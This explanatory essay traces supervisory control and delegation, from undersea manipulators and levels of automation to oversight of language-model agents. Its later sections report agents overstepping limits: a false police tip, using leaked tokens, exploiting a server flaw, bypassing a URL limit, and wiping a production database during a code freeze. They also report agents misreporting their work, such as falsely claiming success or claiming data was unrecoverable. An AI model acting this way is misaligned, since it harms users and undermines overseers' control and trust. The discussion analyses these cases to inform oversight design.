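# Delegating control from a human operator to goal-pursuing agents: supervisory control and safety

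## From steering by hand to supervising an agent

In supervisory control, a person gives goals or instructions to a machine that runs its own control loop, then monitors the machine and steps in when necessary. In manual control, the older arrangement, the operator chooses each action and the machine carries it out at once. A pilot switches from manual to supervisory control by setting an altitude on the autopilot instead of holding the yoke. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, engineers at MIT, proposed supervisory control in 1967 as a way to operate machines in deep space, and engineers have since applied it to undersea vehicles, industrial plants, air defence, aircraft and cars.

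Many of the machines that people now supervise are agents, which sense their situation and choose their own actions toward a goal. A person delegates to an agent by giving it a goal and limited authority to decide how to reach it. Programmers delegate to software agents that write and test code, and drone operators delegate to aircraft that plan their own routes. These people no longer steer, but they still have to keep the operation safe. It is not obvious whether one person can do that well, or what they would need to do so.

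### The control loop

Consider an operator at a power station who inspects the cooling towers with a camera drone. At first she flies it by hand. She watches the video, notices that a gust has pushed the drone toward the concrete, decides to back it away, and moves the stick. The drone responds, the picture changes, and she looks again.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army report on air defence, shows the same loop for any machine with a human operator. Displays show the state of the machine and its surroundings. The operator perceives and interprets them, decides what to do and moves the controls, and the machine's response then appears on the displays. Engineers call the loop closed because following it from any point leads back to that point. Under manual control it stays closed only while the operator pays attention, so if she looks away for five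 seconds, nobody is correcting for the wind during that time.

Once the drone has a position sensor and a computer that compares its actual position with its intended one, it can close the fast loop by itself, many times a second. The operator now runs a much slower loop. She gives an instruction, checks the results occasionally, and changes the instruction if she does not like them.

Sheridan's standard diagram of this arrangement, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce, has two computers between the person and the process. One is located with the machine and runs it. The other is located with the operator, takes her commands and gives her advice. For the drone, these are the flight computer on board and the tablet in her hands. In normal operation she never deals with the flight computer directly. This spares her a great deal of work, but her information about the towers comes through both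 computers, so she misses whatever they leave out unless she happens to look up and see it herself.

### Undersea origins

Engineers had strong reasons to accept that loss of contact under water. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, especially human supervision of partly autonomous machines. Remote vehicles had already proved useful in 1966, when one raised a lost hydrogen bomb off Palomares, Spain, after a crewed submersible had become entangled in the bomb's parachute.

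The difficulty was the link to the surface. A cable carries signals well, but at great depth its weight and drag hamper the vehicle. An acoustic link needs no cable, but it is slow and carries little data. Brooks and Sheridan (1979), in *Superman*, calculated the resulting delay for the operator. Sound travels about 1,600 metres per second in water, so at that depth a command takes a second to reach the vehicle and the return signal takes another. A coarse picture of 128 by 128 points would take about two more seconds to assemble on the surface, so an operator who moves the arm waits about four seconds to see the result.

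People cope with such delays by moving a little, stopping, and waiting for the picture to catch up. This works, but it is very slow. Brooks and Sheridan cite earlier experiments on manipulation in space in which a time delay could multiply completion times by four or more. Turbid water is worse because the picture may disappear altogether.

Supervision works around the delay by keeping the fast control loop at the bottom, where both the arm's sensors and the computer that reads them are. The operator on the surface sends down short instructions, such as an order to remove a nut, and a one-second delay in receiving them does little harm. If the link fails, the vehicle can carry on, stop, or come up.

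In 1978 nobody could build a fully autonomous robot that was capable of undersea work. Undersea jobs vary too much for fixed automation, and the MIT group judged that the most reliable approach was to give a human operator modest help from a computer. Sheridan's rule was that "we automate what we understand and can predict" and hope that the supervisor will take care of the rest. Machine intelligence is far less scarce now, so this part of the argument is weaker, but the part about delay still holds because the speed of sound hasn't changed.

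### The SUPERMAN experiments

Brooks, then a master's student under Sheridan, built a system called SUPERMAN to test whether supervision helps. It had a remote arm with six degrees of freedom, a computer, and a panel of buttons for teaching the arm tasks. To teach it to remove a nut, the operator placed the hand on the nut and pressed a button to record the position, then turned the hand half a turn and recorded the new position. The finished program gripped the nut, turned it, pulled back and checked the force. If the force exceeded a threshold, the nut was still on the bolt, so the program turned it again. The program stored each position relative to the first, so it worked on a nut at any angle once the operator had placed the hand on it.

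Brooks and Sheridan compared this with four kinds of manual control. In two, the operator set the speed of the arm's movements, using switches in one and a joystick in the other. In the other two, the operator moved a replica arm and the remote arm copied it. Only one of these had force feedback, which let the operator feel the resistance the remote arm met. Operators watched the work on television through one or two cameras. Seven people took part: two novices with three hours of practice, four trained operators with about 20 hours on average, and Brooks himself, who had more than 200. They performed 680 runs across six tasks.

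| Task | Time under supervisory control | Errors under supervisory control |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a tool from a rack | Shorter than in every manual mode except the replica arm with force feedback | Fewer, though barely fewer than with the force-feedback arm |
| Return the tool | Shorter than in every manual mode except the replica arm with force feedback | Fewer than in every manual mode except the replica arm with force feedback |
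| Remove a nut | Shorter than in every manual mode except the replica arm with force feedback | Fewer than in every manual mode |
| Sort 13 blocks into two buckets by size | Longer than with either replica arm, shorter than with joystick or switches | Fewer, but with a new kind of error |
| Open or close a valve | With one camera, shorter than in every manual mode; with two, shorter only than in the harder manual modes | Markedly fewer |
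| Fill a bucket with a shovel | Longer than with either replica arm, shorter than with joystick or switches | None |

In the sorting task, people occasionally made a new kind of error by pressing the wrong button on the panel, which sent the block to the wrong bucket. Novices gained more from supervision than trained operators did.

Brooks and Sheridan concluded that supervisory control improved on every form of manual control except the replica arm with force feedback. Their shorter paper on the same work, *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, adds that this arm was slightly faster than supervisory control but more prone to error. The results varied by task, though, and in sorting and digging the replica arm without force feedback was also faster than supervisory control.

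There are also reasons to be careful with the numbers. No task had more than three subjects, and the valve and digging tasks had only one, Brooks. For the nut and the valve, nobody ran the supervisory condition from start to finish. Brooks and Sheridan instead added the computer's fixed execution time to the time operators needed to reach the object by hand. The experiments also left out the delay and the slow picture, the two problems that had motivated the scheme, because neither was ready in time. Brooks and Sheridan reply that including them could only have made manual control look worse, so the comparison favours manual control. That is mostly right, but the supervisor still had to steer the hand to the nut, and a delay would slow that part too.

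A more serious omission is programming time. The clock started with the program already written, and Brooks and Sheridan express the time for a task as the time to locate the object plus the time to do the job. This hardly matters for a nut that has to come off every week, but for a job that comes up once, programming time could easily outweigh all the times in the table. Sheridan and Verplank had hypothesized that, counting programming and execution together, supervision would be faster than manual control only above some level of task complexity. The SUPERMAN data neither confirmed nor refuted this.

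*Supervisory control of remote manipulation* reports a separate preliminary trial that also found shorter completion times under supervision, and a preference for supervision over manual control. Brooks and Sheridan noticed afterward that their subjects had complained of fatigue and boredom during the manual runs and needed rests, but had done the supervisory runs back to back without complaint. They had not designed the experiment to test this difference, however, and a short session is poor evidence of how operators would feel after a whole shift of watching.

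### What the supervisor does

Teaching the machine is part of the supervisor's work, although the times measured for SUPERMAN did not include it. Sheridan divides that work into five functions: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. The drone operator plans when she decides to inspect the towers today, starting with the north side. She teaches when she enters this plan into the drone's computer. She monitors when she divides her attention among the displays to check that all is going well. She intervenes when she changes the instruction in mid-flight or takes over the controls herself. She learns as she builds a mental model of the drone, which lets her predict what it will do in situations new to her.

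In the 1979 version of the list, Brooks and Sheridan had the supervisor plan, teach, monitor, correct and trust. The later list seems better, because an operator who has learned where the drone goes wrong has some basis for trusting it elsewhere.

Sheridan arranges the five functions in three nested loops. The innermost loop is monitoring, which leads back to itself. The operator glances at the display, then either looks more closely or waits until the next glance. The middle loop runs from intervening back to teaching. If she halts the drone because it is flying too close to the concrete, she must give it a new distance before it goes on. The outermost loop runs from learning back to planning, since she plans next month's inspection using what she learned in this one. For the drone, the inner loop might repeat every few seconds and the outer one a dozen times a year.

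Hawley and colleagues conclude from this that operators should learn to monitor and intervene first, then to teach, and only then to plan, with periods of real work in between. Manual flying skill enters this training only as one form of intervention, so a power station's best pilot won't necessarily make a good supervisor.

### Levels of automation

The five functions describe what the person does, but not how much say she keeps. For that, engineers often turn to a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank. In a later version by Sheridan it runs roughly as follows:

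1. The operator does everything without help.
2. The computer lays out the full set of possible actions.
3. The computer narrows the set to a few.
4. The computer recommends one action.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the operator approves.
6. The computer allows the operator a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. The computer acts and always tells the operator afterwards.
8. The computer acts and tells the operator only if asked.
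9. The computer acts and tells the operator only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, and ignores the operator.

Suppose the drone's software finds a dark streak on a tower. At level 4 it recommends a closer look. At level 5 it flies closer once the operator agrees, at level 6 it flies closer in ten seconds unless she objects, and at level 7 it flies closer and notifies her afterward. The step from level 5 to level 6 is bigger than it looks, because if the operator is away, the drone now goes ahead instead of waiting for her.

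The scale deals mainly with choosing and acting, and does not cover how the machine gathers or interprets information. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore rates four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying the action out. The drone might take its photographs with no help, sort them with some help, and leave every decision about repairs to an engineer, a combination that a single number can't describe.

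The Patriot air defence system shows why the separation matters. In both Gulf wars, it successfully engaged ballistic missiles in an automatic mode with a human monitor. It also attacked friendly forces, especially in the war that began in 2003. Hawley and colleagues attribute these attacks to misclassified radar tracks, which is a fault in the analysis. An operator who could veto the launch would still have had to rely on the wrong classification.

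The main objection to all such scales is that automating part of a job changes the work left to the person. A drone operator who flies by hand knows where the drone is because she has just put it there. Once the flying is automated, she has to find out from a display. The scales instead imply that a piece of the job can pass to the machine while the rest stays as it was. That idea is old. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each do best, so that designers could assign every task to the better party. In 2002 Sidney Dekker and David Woods ridiculed the belief in such clean substitution as a kind of "abracadabra".

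The work of Parasuraman and colleagues partly answers this objection. They accept its premise, writing that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and they make those changes the test of a design. For each level being considered, the designer should ask how it would affect the operator's workload and situation awareness (her grasp of what is happening and what comes next), whether it would make her complacent, and whether her skills would decay. The designer should then consider the reliability of the automation and the consequences of failure. On this view, the scale only lists the options, and a designer can use it without assuming that they leave the work unchanged.

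The reply helps designers only if they can predict how a given level of automation will affect the operator. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that they can. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments had found that the degree of automation predicts performance, workload and situation awareness, but only four of those experiments included participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning reexamined those four and added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator. Of the 15 rank correlations they report, 12 were zero, and the other three did not all have the same sign. Five studies are not many, and a zero correlation may only mean that a study was too small to detect an effect, but these results give little support for using levels of automation as a design tool for control rooms.

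Practitioners have had trouble with levels too. According to a US aviation report that Jamieson and Skraaning quote, several airlines began with rigid definitions of levels and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight management system on and off independently, and the combinations can't be ranked in a single order from least to most automated. A separate scale for each function, much as in the 2000 model, could address this, but Jamieson and Skraaning worry that this approach would end up describing every case individually and make no general predictions.

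David Kaber, the researcher they are responding to, grants that the findings on levels conflict. He still defends the scales because they are handy and because he thinks designers should not discard them before something better is available. This defends the scales better as a vocabulary than as predictors, since the lack of an alternative does not make a poor forecast more accurate. "Level 6" is a compact way to say that the machine will act unless someone objects, and the standards body SAE has adopted its own six levels for driving automation. But a designer still has to find out how the operator will cope with the chosen level.

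### Automation and agents

The ten levels also miss that a machine can act without asking anyone and still do only what somebody wrote down beforehand. SUPERMAN worked this way, even though it used sensors. Its program for putting in a bolt measured forces and responded to them, and it could recognise a crossed thread, a thread that had not caught, and a tight bolt. Brooks had thought of each of these cases and written a branch for it, but the program had no branch for a snapped bolt.

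An agent receives a goal and works out the means. The operator at the power station now stops flying the drone and tells it to inspect the cooling towers. The drone chooses the order of the towers, the path around each one, and which spots to photograph again. If a crane blocks the planned approach, it looks for another. Nobody scripted this sequence of actions, and it may well be different next month.

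The boundary is not sharp. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan describes a supervisor of space robots who gives the same machine goals, constraints, plans, contingencies, suggestions and orders. The machine then carries out the task using its own sensing and intelligence. A goal, unlike an order, leaves the machine to choose the action, and most real instructions fall somewhere in between. A rough test is whether the operator can work out in advance what the machine will do in a given situation. She could do this with SUPERMAN by reading the program, but with an agent she knows only the goal and the limits she has set, and must otherwise rely on experience.

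This changes the supervisor's work more than a step up the ten-level scale would. When a machine follows a written program, the supervisor can treat any departure from it as a fault. But when the drone turns away from the second tower, it may have found a better approach or lost its way, and the two can look the same on the tablet. Her instruction also matters more, because the drone will fill in whatever she leaves out. "Inspect the cooling towers" does not specify how close to the concrete the drone may fly or how much battery it must keep for the return flight.

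## How a goal is handed over and turned into actions

The operator could fill those gaps by specifying every movement, but then she would be programming the flight herself. Managers have the same difficulty with employees, and they usually say what they want, add detail where it matters to them, and leave the rest to the employee. In *Delegation Architectures* (2005), Miller proposed that operators of unmanned military vehicles instruct their machines in the same way.

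### What the operator can say

Miller lists five kinds of instruction, which an operator can combine freely. She can name a goal, which is a state of the world she wants, and the agent then uses any available means to reach it or reports that it can't. She can name a plan, a series of actions for the agent to follow regardless of the results. She can list actions or states to avoid. She can require certain actions or states along the way, which Miller calls stipulations. Or she can give the agent a policy, a statement of how much different outcomes are worth to her, to guide it in situations she did not foresee.

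The choice between a goal and a plan matters most when conditions change. If the operator gives the drone a fixed route around each tower and fog comes in, it will fly the route and return with photographs obscured by fog. If she instead asks for clear photographs of all the concrete, it has to wait, try again, or report failure, but she no longer knows where it will fly.

An operator can hand a goal to a machine only if both mean the same thing by the same words. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, argue that the two need a shared hierarchy of tasks. For a drone, "inspect the towers" would be at the top of the hierarchy, the inspection of each tower would be below it, and flying there, circling, taking photographs and coming back would be below that. The operator can give an order at any level, and the machine works out the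 levels below.

Miller calls the named tasks plays, after the plays that a sports team learns in advance so that the coach can call one without explaining it. Miller's prototype, a mission planner for unmanned combat aircraft, offered three top-level plays. When the operator chose Airfield Denial, the planning software supplied a template with an approach, an attack and a return, and perhaps a strike on air defences. She had to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. She could then have the software finish the plan, or set the details of the approach herself by deciding which aircraft would go and whether they would fly in formation. She could produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections. If she chose a target beyond their fuel range, the software reported that no plan would work.

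This can also avoid the problem with levels of automation. Miller and Parasuraman redefine a level as a pattern of roles and permissions across tasks. The operator can then set the route around one tower herself and let the drone handle the other towers, without anyone having to rank that combination on a scale.

When Miller described the prototype, nobody had rigorously tested whether it improved performance. Parasuraman, Miller and three colleagues published such tests the same year, using RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Each participant supervised up to eight robots against an opposing team of equal size, using plays, manual control by waypoints, or both. In the first experiment, plays raised the success rate and shortened missions when the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. In the second, participants performed best when they could combine plays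 with manual control, although they reported slightly more workload. The third compared eight interfaces, which differed in how abstract an order could be and whether it could go to several robots at once. Participants performed better with the flexible interfaces when they supervised four robots, but not when they supervised eight.

The last result probably occurred because deciding how to delegate also takes time, and operators with eight robots had none to spare. The study used simulated robots and a simple version of the playbook, so the results are encouraging for small teams but don't settle much about real robots.

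People who delegate to language-model agents now mostly type what they want in ordinary sentences instead of using the playbook. This is much easier to start with, but nobody has agreed beforehand on what the words mean. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out that a manager can ask an employee "do you see why this matters" and correct a misunderstanding in conversation. An AI agent lacks the employee's professional training, and a good answer from it does not guarantee that it will act accordingly. The operator therefore has to put more of what they care about into the instruction.

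### A delegation written out

For the drone, such an instruction might look like this:

| Part | What the operator writes |
|---|---|
| Goal | Photograph all the outer concrete of the cooling towers today, sharply enough to show a crack one millimetre wide. |
| Limits | Stay at least five metres from the concrete and inside the site fence. Do not fly over people. Land with at least a quarter of the battery left. |
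| Permitted means | Choose the order of the towers, the route and the camera settings, and repeat any photograph. Do not change the flight limits stored on board. |
| Stopping and asking | Return and land if gusts exceed ten metres per second or the link to the tablet fails for 30 seconds. Ask if some of the concrete is out of reach within the limits. |
| Priorities | The limits come first, then sharp photographs, then finishing today. |

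In Miller's terms, the first row is a goal, the second consists mostly of states to avoid, and the last is a crude policy. The operator leaves the choice of route to the drone because, once there, it will have more information about cranes and gusts than she does.

The drone can follow the five-metre limit because it can measure its distance from the concrete, but it cannot follow "Do not fly over people" unless it can detect people. Miller says delegation requires the supervisor to know what the subordinate can and cannot do. An operator who didn't know the drone's limits would probably think the instruction about people safer than it is.

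### From goal to action

Software then has to turn the instruction into movement. Engineers have designed this software in several ways, and the design affects what the operator can look up when the drone does something odd.

The belief-desire-intention design keeps three kinds of record, which Jennings and Bussmann (2003) describe as what the agent knows, what it wants and what it is doing. Despite the names, these are ordinary data in a computer. Engineers have used the design in air traffic control, process control and fault diagnosis, among other things. The agent runs through a cycle over and over. Suppose the drone is on its way to the second tower:

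1. It updates its beliefs. The range sensor detects something where the map has empty air, so the drone records an obstacle there.
2. It chooses a goal. The second tower is still the nearest one without photographs, so the drone keeps it.
3. It commits to a plan. It picks a stored plan that suits the new situation, an approach from the east, and stops comparing alternatives.
4. It acts by flying the first leg.
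5. It reconsiders. If the plan has succeeded, has become impossible or no longer serves a goal, the drone drops it. Otherwise it flies the next leg.

Designers have to tune how often an agent reconsiders its plans. In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simulated grid world to compare bold agents, which seldom reconsidered, with cautious agents, which reconsidered often. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted less time thinking, but cautious agents did better when it changed fast.

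This design suits a supervisor because she can check why the drone is acting as it is. When the drone turns away from the tower, the operator can open its records and find an obstacle to the north and a plan to approach from the east, so she can tell that it is taking a detour and isn't lost. But the records contain only what the drone has sensed and what its programmers gave it a way to represent. If the sensor missed a cable, the belief list will show no sign that anything is missing.

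A second design splits the work by speed. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction* (1997), describe a three-layer version they used for space robots at NASA. The top layer is a planner, which turns a goal into a partly ordered list of tasks, accounting for time and resources. The middle layer is a sequencer, which breaks each task into smaller ones and switches on the skills they need. These skills form the bottom layer and run the fast control loops. Some skills act, while others detect events and report them to the sequencer, which then ends or replaces the action. The sequencer also intervenes if an action takes too long or the planner changes the plan.

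For the drone, the planner would put the towers in an order that suits the battery and the daylight. The sequencer would turn "inspect tower two" into instructions to fly to the tower, circle it and check the photographs. One of the skills would hold the drone five metres from the concrete in a gust. The operator could usefully read the planner's list and the sequencer's agenda, but the skill would make its corrections too quickly for her to follow.

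The NASA group's display for the sequencer showed people less as the robot took over more of the work. When a person operated the robot, the display showed both the agenda of tasks and the robot's updated record of the world. When person and robot shared the work, it showed only the agenda. When the robot worked alone, it showed neither unless the user asked. A supervisor's only job at that point is to understand what the robot is doing, so hiding both by default was a poor choice. It would make sense if the display were meant to help people do their own part of the task.

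The third design is an agent that runs a language model in a loop. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent as a language model with access to tools, such as programs and outside services. The person supplies the task, clarifies it and approves actions when required. In a typical version, a program sends the model the task, a description of the tools and a record of everything so far. The model produces text, which may include a request to use a tool. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. A coding agent fixing a failing test might open the test, edit a file, run the test, see it fail again and make another edit. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit on time or cost.

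This loop doesn't require beliefs, goals and plans to be stored separately. A plan, if the model writes one, is text in the record, and so is a limit, unless software outside the model enforces it. The operator gets a complete list of tool requests and results, which is an excellent record of what the agent did. The agent's reasons are much harder to establish, because the reasoning a model writes down can leave out what led to a request. The agent's reports of success can also be wrong. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which researchers attacked live agents to find their weaknesses, and some of the agents reported that a task was complete when the state of the system showed that it wasn't. A programmer should therefore look at the test results before she reads the agent's summary of them.

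### Where the handover breaks down

The most common gap in an instruction is something the person thought too obvious to mention. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model sent the police a tip in which the writer recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The model's instructions barred logging in and sharing personal information. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, they also barred creating accounts and submitting destructive content, but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms.

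Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was making up example content, not trying to deceive anyone. That seems plausible, and it makes the case a more useful warning. A human tester would have known without being told that a form on a police website goes to the police. Anthropic can add a rule about forms, but the people writing the rules still have to anticipate other cases like this.

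Other failures come from goals that conflict. Rueß (2022) notes in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* that a robot companion that serves one person well may act against what others want. One person's goals can also conflict. Baum and colleagues imagine the head of a research group whose student urgently needs her time on the day a funder expects a report. The head may never have decided which comes first, so her agent has to decide.

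Miller proposes expressing priorities as numbers. In a system for allocating battlefield communications, each commander assigns a value to kinds of request, and rules settle what happens when commanders disagree. In one example, the local commander values a request at 0.9. The next commander up overrules that with 0.5. The one above values it at 0.7 and averages the two, so the request ends up at 0.6, which none of them chose. The rules always give the machine a priority to use, but whether it is a good one depends on values people set before they saw the request.

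An agent can also reach the stated goal by a step its operator never approved. Miehling and colleagues cite an experiment in a simulated workplace in which an agent could not find a particular user, so it renamed another user to match. Any later step that looked for that name would then have succeeded. This left a user with the wrong name, although the goal was acceptable and the agent broke no stated limit.

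Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes the Philadelphia case and others in which Claude models got around obstacles. In one evaluation, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form submitted the real one, because the copy failed to load or the model had closed it by accident. In another, Claude Mythos 5 found access tokens in the settings file that a local government's property map sends to browsers, and used them to query the map's server directly for data otherwise available only for a fee. Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server, and used it to run commands there and finish its calculation. Several models used free link-shortening services to get around a length limit that Anthropic had set on web addresses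 to protect against attacks.

Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and, as Search Engine Journal reports, calls most of this behaviour persistence. The word fits, and the problem is hard to remove because people want agents to be persistent. When a crane blocks the drone's approach, the operator wants it to find another way. The five-metre limit also rules out certain routes, and software that looks only for a way to the photographs may treat it as just another obstacle, even though the operator wants it there. The web cases are less clear, since the map's server sends its tokens to every visitor's browser. Whether a visitor may use them to avoid a fee depends on what the owner intended, which the settings file does not establish.

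Stating the limit does not always help, because an agent can misjudge where it applies. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, the instructions told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted several times anyway because it wrongly expected another confirmation page.

In an earlier case, an agent broke a limit that was hard to misread. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to be changed, but the agent ran a command that wiped the live production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began separating development databases from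 production ones automatically.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent generated one stating that it had panicked. This is poor evidence of what went wrong, because the model generated that text afterwards in the same way as any other answer. The more useful facts are that the freeze existed only as words in the conversation and that the agent had the access it needed to delete the data, and Replit's remedy addressed that access.

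### Control before execution

Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, more than two months after the model sent it. Baum and colleagues argue that people who oversee fast agents will often find out late what an agent has done, so they have to exercise much of their control before it starts.

One example is an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the leader of a research group. If she approves every reply, she loses the time she hoped to save, but if she only checks the overall pattern now and then, she discovers problems too late. The agent may have a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a slot that is already full. But students tend to ask at short notice, so after a week the agent has mostly turned away students, which she would never have wanted.

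Since neither kind of review is enough, Baum and colleagues want her to write a "normative agenda" before the agent begins. It sets out the purposes of the delegation, the limits of the agent's authority, what the agent should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda for the next round. In terms of Sheridan's five functions, her control shifts from monitoring to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. She can still intervene during the work, but she does so mainly when a condition in the agenda calls for it.

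The premise least open to doubt is that no one can approve every action an agent takes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving each action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds that reviewers do worse when requests come too often or under time pressure, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how people can start approving requests by reflex.

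As a middle course between approving everything and reviewing patterns, the operator can approve only the few actions that would be hard to undo. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends human decisions at set points, chosen according to risk, reversibility and sensitivity. A coding agent may run thousands of commands in a week, but very few of them delete a production database, so a person could easily approve those. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes software that traces which planned actions depend on the one awaiting approval and lets the others go ahead. The drone, for example, can photograph one tower while the operator decides whether it may approach another over the car park.

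Approvals of this kind happen during execution. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) requires the person to be there before the consequential change, which can be after the agent has started. Baum and colleagues can fairly reply that somebody must still decide in advance which actions will wait for approval, and they include such conditions in their agenda. But this makes their conclusion more modest, because the operator who decides beforehand where the agent must stop may still make the most important decision during the run.

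Pattern review comes too late for some harms but not others. If the agent has turned away four students this week, the group leader can apologise and see them next week, but if it has sent an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, she can't get it back. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the related point that rollback may be impossible after a consequential and irreversible action. So the case for deciding things beforehand is strong for irreversible actions and fairly weak for the rest, where inspecting and correcting actions afterwards may take less effort than trying to foresee everything.

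*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar facts, that people must judge an agent's work while it is going on. It argues that because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, nobody can list all their possible actions and failures beforehand. The Philadelphia tip supports this. Hardly anyone would think to write "do not invent evidence about a murder" in the instructions for a web-browsing test, but a person who saw the form before it went out would almost certainly have stopped it.

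Baum and colleagues accept that the first agenda will have gaps. They rely on inspection to find them, with trial runs in a sandbox (a closed test environment) to catch some before they cause harm. This works well for correspondence, which offers hundreds of similar cases a week to learn from, but much less well for a job the agent does only once or one where the first mistake could do serious harm.

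Finally, the agent has to follow the agenda. *Think Before You Act* (2026) reports a test of a system that retrieves the relevant rules and has a language model reason about them before it acts. The system made the right decision about compliance 95% of the time and never called in a human without good reason. In two cases it retrieved the right rules, identified the conflict, and still decided wrongly. At that rate, an agent making 40 such decisions an hour would get about two wrong. A real secretary agent would probably make fewer mistakes, because most letters raise no question of rules, but a 95% success rate is not enough for an operator to let it take irreversible actions unsupervised.

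Baum and colleagues would postpone the use of high-risk agents until somebody can build ones that follow their agenda and whose work people can inspect and correct.

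## Who decides, and when authority changes hands

People already use agents that don't meet this standard, and they limit the risk by keeping a say in some decisions. How much say they need depends on the action and can change during a job.

### Consent, veto and report

Suppose a crane blocks the drone's route to the third tower, and the only other route crosses the staff car park, which looks empty. The drone can propose this route and wait for the operator's consent, or announce it and start flying it after ten seconds unless she vetoes it. It can also fly the route and report afterwards, or fly it and report nothing. These options are roughly levels 5, 6, 7 and 10 on the ten-level scale.

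Requiring the operator's consent gives her the most control, but the work stops whenever she is away. If she has gone to a meeting, the drone hovers until its battery runs low and then flies home without the photographs. Frequent requests can also lead her to approve them without reading them.

A veto period lets the drone proceed without a reply by counting the operator's silence as agreement. But she may be silent because she is on the phone, her tablet has lost its link, or she is still reading when the ten seconds run out. Starting the countdown only when she opens the message would prevent some of these cases, but the drone would then have to wait for her again.

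Reporting afterwards suits only actions the operator can undo, such as taking a blurred photograph. When an agent acts alone and reports nothing, people learn of a mistake only when its effects appear.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes autonomy as a setting in the software around the model, which people can adjust for each task and tool. The approval gate in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) classifies actions by whether someone could undo them and how much damage they could do. It blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. For example, it would block a flight outside the site fence, allow a repeated photograph, and ask a person about the car park.

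The best feature of this design is that it sends actions nobody anticipated to a person for approval. For instance, an approval gate would have held back the false tip to the Philadelphia police unless somebody had marked web forms as low-risk. The drawback is that people receive more requests, and developers can reduce these only by classifying actions more finely, which leaves them with more rules to maintain.

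### Who adjusts the agent's authority

An arrangement that works in calm weather may give the agent too much authority in gusty wind. Adjustable autonomy lets the agent's authority grow or shrink during operation. The operator, the agent or a separate program can make the change.

An operator can set rules beforehand about when her authority applies. *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2008) gives the example of a rule that the aircraft must consult her about where to land in a medical emergency. Such rules keep her in charge, but she has to write a great many of them, some may conflict, and the agent cannot adapt by itself. She can also change the agent's authority by hand during the flight, provided she notices that it needs changing.

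If the agent decides when control changes hands, it can ask for help as soon as it runs into trouble. Mercier and colleagues complain that the operator then has little initiative and mostly answers requests. A bigger problem is that an agent that misjudges a situation may also misjudge whether it needs help. For example, when Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form it had been told not to submit, it expected another confirmation page, so a rule to ask before the final step would probably have made no difference.

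Using a separate program avoids relying on the agent's assessment of its own work. Mercier and colleagues propose one that looks for conflicts, such as an operator and an autopilot steering the same vehicle in different directions, and resolves them by reassigning tasks and other resources. Their program can also question the operator's commands, which most earlier schemes accepted as they were. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Supervisory Control for Cyber-Physical Networks* (Firouznia, Peng and Hui, 2018) proposes a controller that divides jobs between person and machine using a mathematical model of how stress affects human decisions. This approach depends heavily on the accuracy of that model. The coordinating program in *Agent-Native Applications* has the simpler job of deciding which agents' requests reach a person, and it starts a review itself when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting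 costs.

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) represents an agent's authority as a number between 0 and 1, which a learned program lowers as risk rises. At intermediate values, the system blends the agent's action with a safer default. This could work for an investment portfolio, since a mixture of two portfolios is also a portfolio, but not for a drone deciding whether to cross a car park, since it must either cross or not. Sun gives proofs and a plan for experiments, but no experimental results yet.

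### The threshold for acting without asking

Whoever adjusts an agent's authority needs a rule for when the agent should go ahead. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz derived one for LookOut, a program that estimated from an email whether the reader wanted to schedule a meeting, then opened the calendar, asked the reader, or did nothing.

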